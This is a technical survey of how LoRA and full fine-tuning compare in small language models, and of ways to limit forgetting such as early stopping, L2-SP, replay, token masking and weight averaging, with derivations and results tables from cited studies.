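Prefix tuning keeps all the model's weights fixed. It adds a few artificial tokens to the prompt and trains the vectors that represent them, sometimes in every layer. Using 16 such tokens in all 12 of GPT-2's layers means training 12 × 768 × 16, or 147,456, numbers. The tokens use up some of the model's context, and the method seems to work poorly when data is scarce. When Hu and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on 100 examples from MNLI, two versions of prefix tuning scored 37.6% and 48.3%, while LoRA scored 63.8% and guessing would score about 33%.

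### Why a few directions may be enough

The idea behind LoRA comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, who in 2020 measured the "intrinsic dimension" of fine-tuning tasks. They trained a short list of numbers $z$ and used a fixed random matrix $P$ to spread it over all the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $z$ at which the tuned model reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, a $z$ of about 200 numbers was enough on one paraphrase-recognition task.

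This is surprising because the 200 directions were random. A random line in three-dimensional space almost always hits a plane but misses another line. Similarly, 200 random directions are likely to contain a good solution only if good solutions extend in nearly all the other directions. Pretraining seems to leave a model surrounded by good solutions to many tasks, so fine-tuning has little left to specify.

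A low intrinsic dimension supports LoRA only indirectly. It doesn't imply that a low-rank change will work, because spreading 200 random directions over all the weights normally produces a full-rank change in each matrix. Hu and colleagues offered low rank as a hypothesis and tested it separately. On GPT-3, LoRA scored 73.4% at translating questions into database queries with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64.

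Smaller models also tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension, which means that a task needs more trainable directions. Nair and Tao take the higher dimension as a reason why full-rank updates are unstable in small models, but the need for more directions is a reason to expect a low-rank adapter to fall short.

More recent experiments confirm that the result depends on the model and the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which often comes close to full fine-tuning with a handful of trained parameters, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), TinyLoRA kept much of LoRA's gain on Qwen2.5-7B but improved Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B little. Those two models had room to improve, since ordinary LoRA at rank 32 raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points, but TinyLoRA's random directions apparently didn't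 include the necessary changes.

For ordinary supervised tuning, a moderate rank is usually enough. When Hu and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Medium to write restaurant descriptions, validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16 and was no lower at rank 512. O'Neill and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on two of their business tasks and found that rank 8 gave a loss 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher than rank 64. Doubling the rank from 64 to 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 nats at best. *How Small Can You Go?* tested the extraction of merchant details and found that Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 scored within 0.2 F1 points of a separately trained version at rank 32.

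### Whether low rank keeps the model close to its starting point

Nair and Tao claim that LoRA keeps the weights in a "trust region" around their pretrained values. They support this with an upper limit on how far a matrix can move:

$$\lVert W - W_0\rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\lVert B\rVert_F\,\lVert A\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The inequality is correct, but it sets no limit in advance, because training changes $B$ and $A$. If their entries grow, the limit grows too.

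The limit is loose under their own settings. In one pass of 156 updates on a 768 by 768 matrix, a learning rate that declines from 0.0002 lets each entry of $B$ reach about 0.016, which gives $B$ a norm of 1.2. Even if $A$ keeps its starting norm of about 1.6, the limit is about 4 × 1.2 × 1.6, or 7.7. Full fine-tuning at a tenth of the rate can move each weight by at most 0.0016, so the whole matrix can move by at most 1.2. Both figures assume that every update pushes the same way, so the real movement would be smaller. Still, these settings allow LoRA to move the matrix about six times as far as full fine-tuning.

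A lower rank doesn't guarantee a smaller change to the weights. Hu and colleagues measured the change to one GPT-3 weight matrix, which had a norm of 61.95. The change had a norm of 6.91 at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64.

An adapter's rank limits how much it can memorise. Rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of GPT-2's 12 layers contain 294,912 weights. If the estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight applies to adapters, they can store 0.6 to 1.2 million bits, well short of the 3.6 million needed to memorise 10,000 mathematics problems word for word. But at a loss of 4 nats per token, memorising Shakespeare's sonnets would take only about 0.12 million bits. The limit therefore restricts memorisation less when the dataset is smaller, which is consistent with the LoRA runs that overfitted on a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

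Part of LoRA's apparent advantage could come from dropout, which randomly blanks some inputs to discourage memorisation. Nair and Tao trained their adapters with 5% dropout but used none for full fine-tuning.

In *BQ-LoRA* (2026), low rank alone gave poor protection. QLoRA training on Alpaca instructions lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 54.3% to 43.3% and raised its perplexity by 0.59. With adapters stored in a much coarser, binary form, the model scored 52.7% and its perplexity stayed within 0.06 of the untuned model's. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used only two seeds, but the 11-point loss with QLoRA clearly left the model worse than untuned.

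#### Intruder dimensions

Nair and Tao also argue that full fine-tuning pushes small models into "intruder dimensions", which they describe as sharply curved directions unrelated to the models' existing knowledge. They think LoRA filters these out. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for something they found in LoRA models and almost never in fully tuned ones.

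Their definition uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one direction of the input, $v_i$, and produces one direction of output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Shuttleworth and colleagues call an output direction in the tuned matrix an intruder if its cosine similarity to every output direction in the pretrained matrix is below some threshold. A new direction can be unlike all the pretrained ones even though they cover the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 768 directions has a similarity of only 0.036 to each.

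Low rank makes strong intruders likely because it concentrates the change in a few directions. In the GPT-3 matrix, a rank-4 change with a norm of 6.91 must have at least one direction with a strength of about 3.5 or more, compared with a typical strength of about 0.56 in the pretrained matrix. For the rank-64 change, the strongest direction could be as weak as 0.45.

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the ten strongest directions in every matrix of RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, and of Llama-2-7B. They looked for intruders, which are strong directions in the fine-tuned model that are unlike any in the pretrained one. The Llama models had intruders at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but one trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none.

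The researchers then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix without retraining the model. In a rank-256 Llama model tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting and contribute little to the new task.

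LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the comparisons, even when both methods were equally accurate on the new task. So Nair and Tao are right that LoRA tends to preserve more, but intruder dimensions can't be the reason. But LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. It also forgot earlier tasks faster when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, with each new task adding its own intruder dimensions. This happened at every rank, and the lowest ranks forgot fastest.

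### How the two methods compare

Some studies find that LoRA performs much better than full fine-tuning, while others find that it performs much worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in dataset size, learning rate, evaluation method, and how much the task differs from the pretraining data.

#### Amount of data

Two early studies found that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning when there were very few training examples. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on samples of MNLI. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of RoBERTa-base on 12 language tasks, with 10 or 20 training seeds for each.

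| Study | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 100 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| | 1,000 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| | 10,000 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| | 392,000 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | under 1,000 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| | 1,000 to 10,000 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| | over 10,000 | 91.3 | 90.6 |

RoBERTa-base is about the size of the models that Nair and Tao warn about, and LoRA's eight-point lead on the smallest datasets seems to support their warning, though that lead is an average over just three tasks. On one of them, WSC, both methods scored 63.46% with no variation between seeds, which suggests that every model gave the same answer to every question. On COPA, full fine-tuning scored 54.7%, barely above guessing, and LoRA scored 66.4%. The fully tuned models may have failed to train properly, like the unstable BERT runs, in which case better settings might have closed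 the gap.

LoRA wasn't more stable than full fine-tuning in general. On RTE, LoRA averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, while full fine-tuning averaged 73.8% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Prefix tuning had the lowest average on both the small and the medium datasets.

Chen and colleagues also found that in earlier comparisons, many researchers had chosen when to stop training using the same questions on which they reported their scores. This inflated some methods' scores more than others'. On RTE, it raised prefix tuning's score from 57.6% to 66.2% but left full fine-tuning's unchanged at 78.9%.

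Neither study reports a zero-shot baseline, but Hu and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MNLI in a few-shot test with six worked examples. Fully fine-tuning it on 100 examples raised the score by almost 20 points, so scarce data alone didn't make full fine-tuning harmful in this very large model.

#### Learning rate

The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning almost disappears when both use their best learning rates on a few thousand examples. In O'Neill and colleagues' one-epoch experiment, full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a similar result in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). According to O'Neill and colleagues, it found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when LoRA's learning rate is about ten times as high.

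LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning by an average of 0.008 nats in the model with 0.6 billion weights and 0.003 nats in the one with 32 billion. Both differences are tiny, but if small models were especially vulnerable to full fine-tuning, LoRA should have done better than full fine-tuning in the smallest model. The adapters had rank 64 and trained 3% to 13% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so a smaller adapter might have done a little worse.

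The fully tuned models' slightly lower loss didn't make them better at the tasks. In longer runs with the two 8B models, the automated judge rated LoRA about level with full fine-tuning on support and clearly ahead on leasing.

An unsuitable learning rate for full fine-tuning can also make LoRA seem necessary. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared training on problems solved by the same method as the test problems with training on problems that shared only their topic. For four models with 4 to 8 billion weights, sharing a method gave an advantage of 11.1 points with full fine-tuning and 12.0 with LoRA. The fifth model, Mistral-7B, failed to converge under full fine-tuning and fell below its untuned score on two of the four test sets, but LoRA trained it successfully. Full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for all five models,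 so a different rate might also have worked for Mistral-7B.

#### Distance from pretraining

LoRA falls far behind full fine-tuning when the model has a lot to learn. Hu and colleagues expected this, for example when adapting a model to a language it hadn't seen in pretraining. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) tested such a case in *Adapting Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, a second study of Bashkir. They trained on 8,000 documents, cut to 128 tokens each, for three epochs and with three seeds. The last column gives the difference in loss between full fine-tuning and rank-16 LoRA, calculated from the perplexities.

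| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 4.42 | 11.13 | 10.27 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 4.00 | 9.49 | 8.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.34 | 6.53 | 5.93 | 0.57 |

These gaps are widest in the smallest models, and they are 70 to 100 times the average shortfall that O'Neill and colleagues measured in their smallest model. Random variation can't explain them, because perplexity varied by no more than 0.04 between seeds.

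The comparison isn't entirely fair to LoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0002. That is about seven times the best rate for full fine-tuning in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, but only a fifth of the best rate for LoRA. The adapters also changed only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Doubling the rank lowered the loss by no more than 0.1 nats, so rank was probably not the main obstacle. A higher learning rate and adapters on every matrix might have narrowed the gap considerably.

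Despite its low perplexity, the fully tuned GPT-2 medium often switched from Bashkir to English when it generated text, as in the other Bashkir study. Mistral-7B and Phi-2, both tuned with QLoRA, kept to Bashkir. Those models are much larger, however, so the difference may have nothing to do with the tuning method.

LoRA failed badly in one model, DeepSeek-7B, which had a perplexity of 129.55 at rank 8 but 8.98 at rank 16. Arabov and Khaybullina blame a tokeniser poorly suited to Bashkir, but the tokeniser was the same at both ranks, so it can't be the whole explanation.

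LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning on a large dataset in a language the model was pretrained on. Feng and Yang tuned GPT-2 on 283,000 pairs of Quora questions for three epochs. Full fine-tuning reached 89.2% accuracy, while LoRA reached 85.7% at rank 4, 86.3% at rank 8 and 85.2% at rank 16. The validation set had more than 40,000 pairs, so a gap of three points is far too large to be explained by which questions it happened to include. Some of the gap arose because LoRA learned more slowly, since it improved to 87.7% with longer training, compared with 89.9% for full fine-tuning.

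Feng and Yang suggest that rank 16 did worst because three epochs were too few to train the extra parameters. But they kept $\alpha$ at 16, so doubling the rank from 8 to 16 also halved the scale $\alpha/r$. Their LoRA learning rate was only a fifth of the best rate in O'Neill and colleagues' runs, and halving the scale would have slowed learning further. They ran each setting only once, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

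Biderman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), after tuning Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA, and its weight changes had 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapters.

#### Which test decides

LoRA can do slightly worse than full fine-tuning on familiar subjects but much better on new ones. Hu and colleagues tested this with WebNLG, in which a model turns a list of facts into sentences. The training data covered nine categories of subject, and the test added five others. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with reference sentences.

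| Model and method | Trained categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, last two layers only | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, LoRA | 62.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, LoRA | 64.0 | 48.4 |

Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 results are some of the best evidence that LoRA acts as a regulariser in a small model. In GPT-2 Medium, full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than LoRA on trained categories but 19 points lower on new ones. The gap on new categories was much smaller in GPT-2 Large. Training only the last two layers gave the worst results, so reducing the number of trainable weights isn't enough to protect a model. However, Hu and colleagues reused many baseline scores from earlier papers, so the two methods may not have had equally good settings.

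LoRA doesn't protect every ability. In O'Neill and colleagues' 8B models, LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score by similar amounts from the untuned score of about 0.78. A developer who switches to LoRA still needs to limit passes over the data and check general abilities against the untuned model.

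## Ways to restrain full fine-tuning

LoRA can learn too little and still damage general abilities, so a developer may prefer to train every weight and limit the damage in another way. The options include stopping sooner, penalising changes to the weights, adding other text to the training data, and averaging the tuned weights with the original ones. Most of the evidence comes from larger language models, image classifiers or BERT, but replay, which mixes in text like that used in pretraining, is well supported by evidence from text-generating models with fewer than 1 billion weights.

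### Which measure to stop on

With early stopping, a developer saves the weights at intervals, scores each checkpoint on validation data and keeps the best one. This takes little extra compute, but which checkpoint is kept depends heavily on the score used. Validation loss is usually lowest within the first two epochs or so, while accuracy often keeps improving after that. Neither score measures abilities outside the trained task.

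When O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their support task, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell from about 0.78 untuned to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. The judged quality of its support answers didn't fall over those epochs, so a developer who tested only those answers could have missed the drop and kept the eight-epoch model.

Validation loss on the support task doesn't show this damage either. In the eight-epoch comparison of learning-rate schedules, the final validation losses were almost equal, but the IFEval score was 0.15 with a constant rate and 0.39 with a falling one. This suggests that a two-epoch run whose learning rate falls to near zero may do less damage than an eight-epoch run stopped after two, though the evidence is only one pair of runs.

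In the support run, nearly 90% of the drop in IFEval came after the second epoch, which doesn't fit O'Neill and colleagues' claim that most of the erosion comes from fine-tuning itself rather than the extra epochs. IFEval fell with more epochs in about half of their combinations of model, method and task. On the extraction tasks it was already low and stayed flat, so stopping earlier would have preserved little.

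The smallest model in that experiment had 1.7 billion weights. For smaller ones, the best evidence comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, and fully fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each of 12 kinds of text, such as emails, computer code and mathematics problems. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss on the new text. Loss on general web text rose throughout tuning, so even these checkpoints had forgotten something. Models forgot more when tuned on larger datasets because the best checkpoint came later. They estimate that tuning on scientific papers cancelled up to 80% of the progress the smaller models had made in pretraining.

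A safer rule is to measure every checkpoint's loss on general text as well, keep only those whose loss has risen by less than some limit, such as 0.05 nats, and choose the one that does best on the task. For a very small model, general loss is probably a better check than IFEval, because such a model may follow few instructions even before fine-tuning.

Early stopping is least reliable when examples are scarcest, since a dozen validation examples are too few to show which of two neighbouring checkpoints is better. Fixing a small number of epochs in advance may then be better, and Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four. In their LoRA run on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the less familiar tests was highest after the first epoch, at 71.3%.

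### Penalties on changing the weights

Developers can also add a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move. Ordinary weight decay penalises distance from zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that this makes little sense after pretraining, because the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ are a better reference point than zero. Their alternative, L2-SP (for "starting point"), penalises distance from those weights:

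$$\Omega_{\text{decay}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \Omega_{\text{SP}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To see its effect on a single weight, suppose the loss on the new task is lowest at $\theta^*$ and has curvature $h$ there. With L2-SP, training minimises

$$\frac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$$

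Setting the derivative to zero gives $h(\theta-\theta^*) + \lambda(\theta-\theta_0) = 0$, and therefore

$$\theta - \theta_0 = \frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,(\theta^*-\theta_0)$$

The weight moves only $h/(h+\lambda)$ as far as it would if trained on the task alone. With $\lambda = 1$, this fraction is 10/11, or 91%, when $h = 10$, and 0.1/1.1, or 9%, when $h = 0.1$. The penalty therefore barely reduces changes that matter a lot to the new task but greatly shrinks those that matter little, including many that training would make only to fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

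Weight decay multiplies the whole weight by the same fraction, giving $\theta = \frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,\theta^*$. The table shows where a weight ends up if it starts at 0.5 and its best value for the new task is 0.6.

| Curvature | No penalty | L2-SP | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.509 | 0.055 |

When the curvature is low, L2-SP leaves the weight almost where pretraining put it, while weight decay nearly erases it.

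Early stopping has a similar effect. If plain gradient descent starts at $\theta_0$ with learning rate $\eta$, then after $t$ updates

$$\theta_t - \theta_0 = \left[1-(1-\eta h)^t\right](\theta^*-\theta_0)$$

With 100 updates at a rate of 0.01, the weight covers more than 99.9% of the distance when $h = 10$ and 9.5% when $h = 0.1$. Stopping after $t$ updates therefore resembles an L2-SP penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. The resemblance is weaker with AdamW, which moves a weight with small but consistent gradients about as fast as one with large gradients. Early stopping then does less to keep that weight near its pretrained value.

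Over 156 updates at a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight by only about 0.03%. At that strength, pulling the weights toward their original values instead of zero, as L2-SP does, would make no visible difference. L2-SP needs a much stronger penalty to protect the model.

#### Evidence for L2-SP

Li and colleagues tested their penalties on image classifiers, in some cases with only 30 training images per category. Every penalty for moving away from the starting weights did better than ordinary weight decay. However, *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on images that differed from the pretraining data. One plausible reason is that a model with a lot to learn has to move its weights a long way, which L2-SP penalizes.

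The results from language models are no clearer. In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on Dolly, a varied set of instructions and responses, and scored them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. On average, penalising the weights' distance from their original values raised the score by 0.11 points, and penalising their distance from zero raised it by 0.16. If ratings vary by about two points between questions, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.2, so these gains could easily be chance.

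L2-SP is also meant to limit forgetting. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), which uses such a penalty as a baseline for language models, notes that a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its pretrained state but makes it worse at the new task.

Part of the problem is that L2-SP penalizes changes to every weight equally, although pretrained abilities are much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) multiplies the penalty on each weight by an estimate $F_j$ of how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. A weight then makes a fraction $h/(h+\lambda F_j)$ of the move it would make without the penalty. With $h = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, that fraction is 99.9% for a weight with $F_j = 0.01$ and 9% for one with $F_j = 100$. Li and colleagues included a version of this method in their image experiments. Estimating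 $F_j$ requires data from the original task, which a developer may not have.

None of this evidence comes from a text-generating model with fewer than 1 billion weights fine-tuned on few examples, so L2-SP is a reasonable idea for that case but hasn't been tested directly.

### Mixout, dropout and frozen layers

Mixout dates from 2020, when researchers were looking for ways to stabilise BERT. At each update, it temporarily resets a random share $p$ of the weights to their pretrained values and enlarges the changes to the others to compensate. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in weight $j$ since pretraining, that change counts as zero with probability $p$ and as $\Delta_j/(1-p)$ otherwise. For a single unit with inputs $x_j$ and a squared error, averaging over the random choices gives the ordinary loss plus

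$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \Delta_j^2\,x_j^2$$

Mixout therefore works like L2-SP, with a stronger penalty on weights that receive large inputs. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the penalty nine times as strong.

Dropout instead sets random inputs to zero. The same calculation gives the same formula, but with the whole weight $w_j$ in place of the change $\Delta_j$, so dropout pulls weights towards zero, as weight decay does. It does not specifically keep them near their pretrained values. Many recent language models were also pretrained without dropout, so turning it on for fine-tuning disturbs their predictions from the first update.

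In the original experiments, mixout raised BERT's average scores and made training more stable on small classification datasets. BERT is small enough for these results to be relevant, though it doesn't generate text. Methods of this kind helped much less once Zhang and colleagues corrected the fault in BERT's optimiser, so mixout may have been partly compensating for that fault.

Freezing whole layers has worked poorly. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, it did worse than the penalties based on the starting weights. Hu and colleagues got their worst results on new subjects when they trained only the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium, and Shukla and colleagues' GPT-2 overfitted badly even though they trained parts of only three layers. These two results are more relevant here than the image results because they come from small text-generating models. Freezing reduces the number of weights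 that can change but doesn't limit how far the others move.

### Mixing in general text

Replay draws a share $p$ of the training text from pretraining data, so that some of the training can correct damage to old abilities. The model then minimises

$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{pre}}$$

Bethune and colleagues tried shares from 0.1% to 5% and found that 1% was enough to prevent most forgetting. They summarise their runs with a formula for the loss on general text after tuning:

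$$L_{\text{pre}} = L_{\text{pre}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_{\text{pre}}^{0}$ is the loss before tuning, $D$ is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data and $N$ is the number of weights. The other constants depend on the kind of text. For mathematics problems, $B$ is about 9,000, so mixing in 1% general text reduces forgetting as much as making the model about 90 times larger. The table applies the formula to 3 million tokens of mathematics, roughly the amount in Nair and Tao's training set.

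| Weights | Rise in general loss, no replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 109 million | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 334 million | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Without replay, the smallest model's perplexity on general text would double. With replay, most of the remaining rise in loss is the constant $E$, about 0.06 nats. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to their constant learning rate, which undid some of the benefit of the low rates at the end of pretraining.

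The first column is also some of the best evidence that small models forget more, because all these models were pretrained on about 100 tokens per weight and the three smallest shared a learning rate. Riemer and colleagues found instead that larger models forgot more with LoRA. They note that larger models generally forget less when the dataset is large, as in continued pretraining, so the effect of size may depend on the kind of tuning.

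Replay needs little extra text. In one run, the model reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 updates, having seen only about 600,000 tokens of general text. But the text has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of general text and trained for a long time, the model saw the same passages many times and overfitted those too.

#### Effects on the new task

Bethune and colleagues found that replay had almost no effect on performance on the new task, even though it takes up part of the training. When the new data was scarce, as with 900,000 tokens of emails, mixing in a little general text even lowered held-out loss, especially in small models.

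Kotha and Liang (2026) found larger gains from replay in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text, then fully fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They set a demanding baseline by first choosing the best learning rate and number of epochs for tuning without replay. To reach the same loss without replay, tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

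Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces an instability in the first few updates and makes the model less likely to fit noise in a small sample. Replay helped less when the model had already seen some of the target data in pretraining. They measured only loss at this size because the models scored no better than chance on standard tests.

In another test, on web navigation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, from 32.9% without it. The main drawback is longer training, because the model still has to train on all the target data. If half the updates use general text, training takes twice as long.

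#### When the pretraining data isn't available

A model can generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper or a Python program. Their penalty on changed predictions compares the original model's probabilities $p_j$ with the tuned model's probabilities $q_j$ at each position:

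$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

If the original model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.51 nats. The ordinary loss depends on which token the replay text contains: 0.11 nats for the first or 2.30 for the second. Both methods push the model in the same direction on average, but the penalty gives a steadier signal.

Marek and colleagues also tried the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, as replay text. Training on it with the ordinary loss increased forgetting, perhaps because Llama had to learn an unfamiliar mixture of text. The penalty worked well with either source, since it only trains the model to keep its old predictions.

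They also fully fine-tuned a smaller model, with 205 million weights, on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The penalty reduced forgetting most, but using the ordinary loss on replay text worked almost as well. Replay also allowed higher learning rates without the usual forgetting, so training took less time. However, replay can't create spare capacity, so it didn't fully protect their heavily pretrained model with 6 million weights.

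### Choosing which tokens to learn from

Another way to limit the damage is to change the training answers. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) noticed that reference answers contain many tokens to which the untuned model assigns low probability. They compared several ways of avoiding these tokens: training the model on its own correct answers, on its own rewording of the reference answers, or on the reference answers with the unlikely tokens masked so that they don't count towards the loss.

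The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, an instruction-tuned model, after training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, or on MATH. Each figure is the percentage change from the model's score before this training.

| Training answers | MBPP: trained task | MBPP: other tasks | MATH: trained task | MATH: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −21.8 | −38.2 | −22.8 | −36.7 |
| Model's own | +5.7 | −8.1 | +9.1 | −1.7 |
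| Reworded by the model | −4.7 | −3.2 | −28.8 | −14.1 |
| Reference, masked | 0.0 | +0.4 | +7.8 | −2.9 |

Training on the reference answers made the model worse than untuned at the task it was learning, even though the answers were correct. The model had already learned to solve these problems in its own style, and the reference answers may have replaced that style with one that suited it less, as the long reasoning traces did in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

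Masking removed tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which were about 20% to 24% of the total. These tokens have the largest gradients. The gradient for the correct token's raw score is −0.99 when the token's probability is 0.01, but only −0.1 when it is 0.9. Masking took a few minutes of computing, while generating and checking the model's own answers took 12 hours for MBPP and at least two days for MATH.

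Rewording failed on MATH. Wu and colleagues discarded reworded solutions with a wrong final answer but didn't check the intermediate steps, so faulty reasoning may have remained in the training data.

If a task requires facts or terms that the model doesn't know, the tokens that express them will have low probability, and masking will remove what the model most needs to learn. The zero gain on MBPP shows that masking can prevent harm without improving performance on a task. The main results also used LoRA, although Wu and colleagues report that masking preserved other abilities under full fine-tuning too. Gemma, with 2 billion weights, is also much larger than GPT-2 or SmolLM2-135M.

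#### The opposite advice

Ruan and colleagues recommend giving unlikely tokens more weight. They multiply the loss on each token by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 then has a weight of 0.1, and one at 0.01 has a weight of 0.99. Masking would count the first token fully and ignore the second.

In a LoRA run on 100,000 mathematics problems, this method more than halved perplexity at epoch ten. Accuracy on six less familiar tests averaged 60.9%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

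Ruan and colleagues want to stop a model from becoming ever more confident over many epochs about tokens it already predicts, while Wu and colleagues want to avoid the large early changes that damage other abilities. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* is closer to Wu and colleagues' approach, since it gives more weight to whole examples that are easy for the model. Masking seems the better choice for a short run on a small instruction-tuned model, but Ruan and colleagues' method might help if the run has to be long.

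### Averaging the tuned and original weights

A developer can also reduce the damage after training, by moving the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\theta_0 + \tau\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the untuned model, and $\tau = 1$ gives the tuned one. If both losses are roughly quadratic and tuning reached the minimum for the new task, the halfway point keeps 75% of the improvement with only 25% of the forgetting, because each loss grows with the square of the distance from its minimum.

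Averaging can also improve the new task itself. Suppose the best change to a weight is $d$, but a small dataset leads training to a change of $d + e$, where $e$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance from the best value is

$$(1-\tau)^2 d^2 + \tau^2\sigma^2$$

This equals $d^2$ for the untuned weight and $\sigma^2$ for the tuned one, so tuning makes the weight worse whenever $\sigma^2 > d^2$. The best average has $\tau = d^2/(d^2+\sigma^2)$. If $\sigma^2 = 2d^2$, the tuned weight's value is twice the untuned weight's, but averaging them with $\tau = 1/3$ gives $0.67\,d^2$, less than either.

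Hao and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with more weights than examples. Too little tuning leaves a systematic error, too much adds random error, and averaging can balance the two errors better than a penalty alone. Their theorem assumes conditions under which the tuned model already beats the untuned one, so it doesn't directly cover cases where tuning makes a small model worse. The single-weight example suggests that averaging could help in those cases too.

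Their MT-Bench scores show a consistent gain.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty towards zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| The same, then averaged | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty towards original weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
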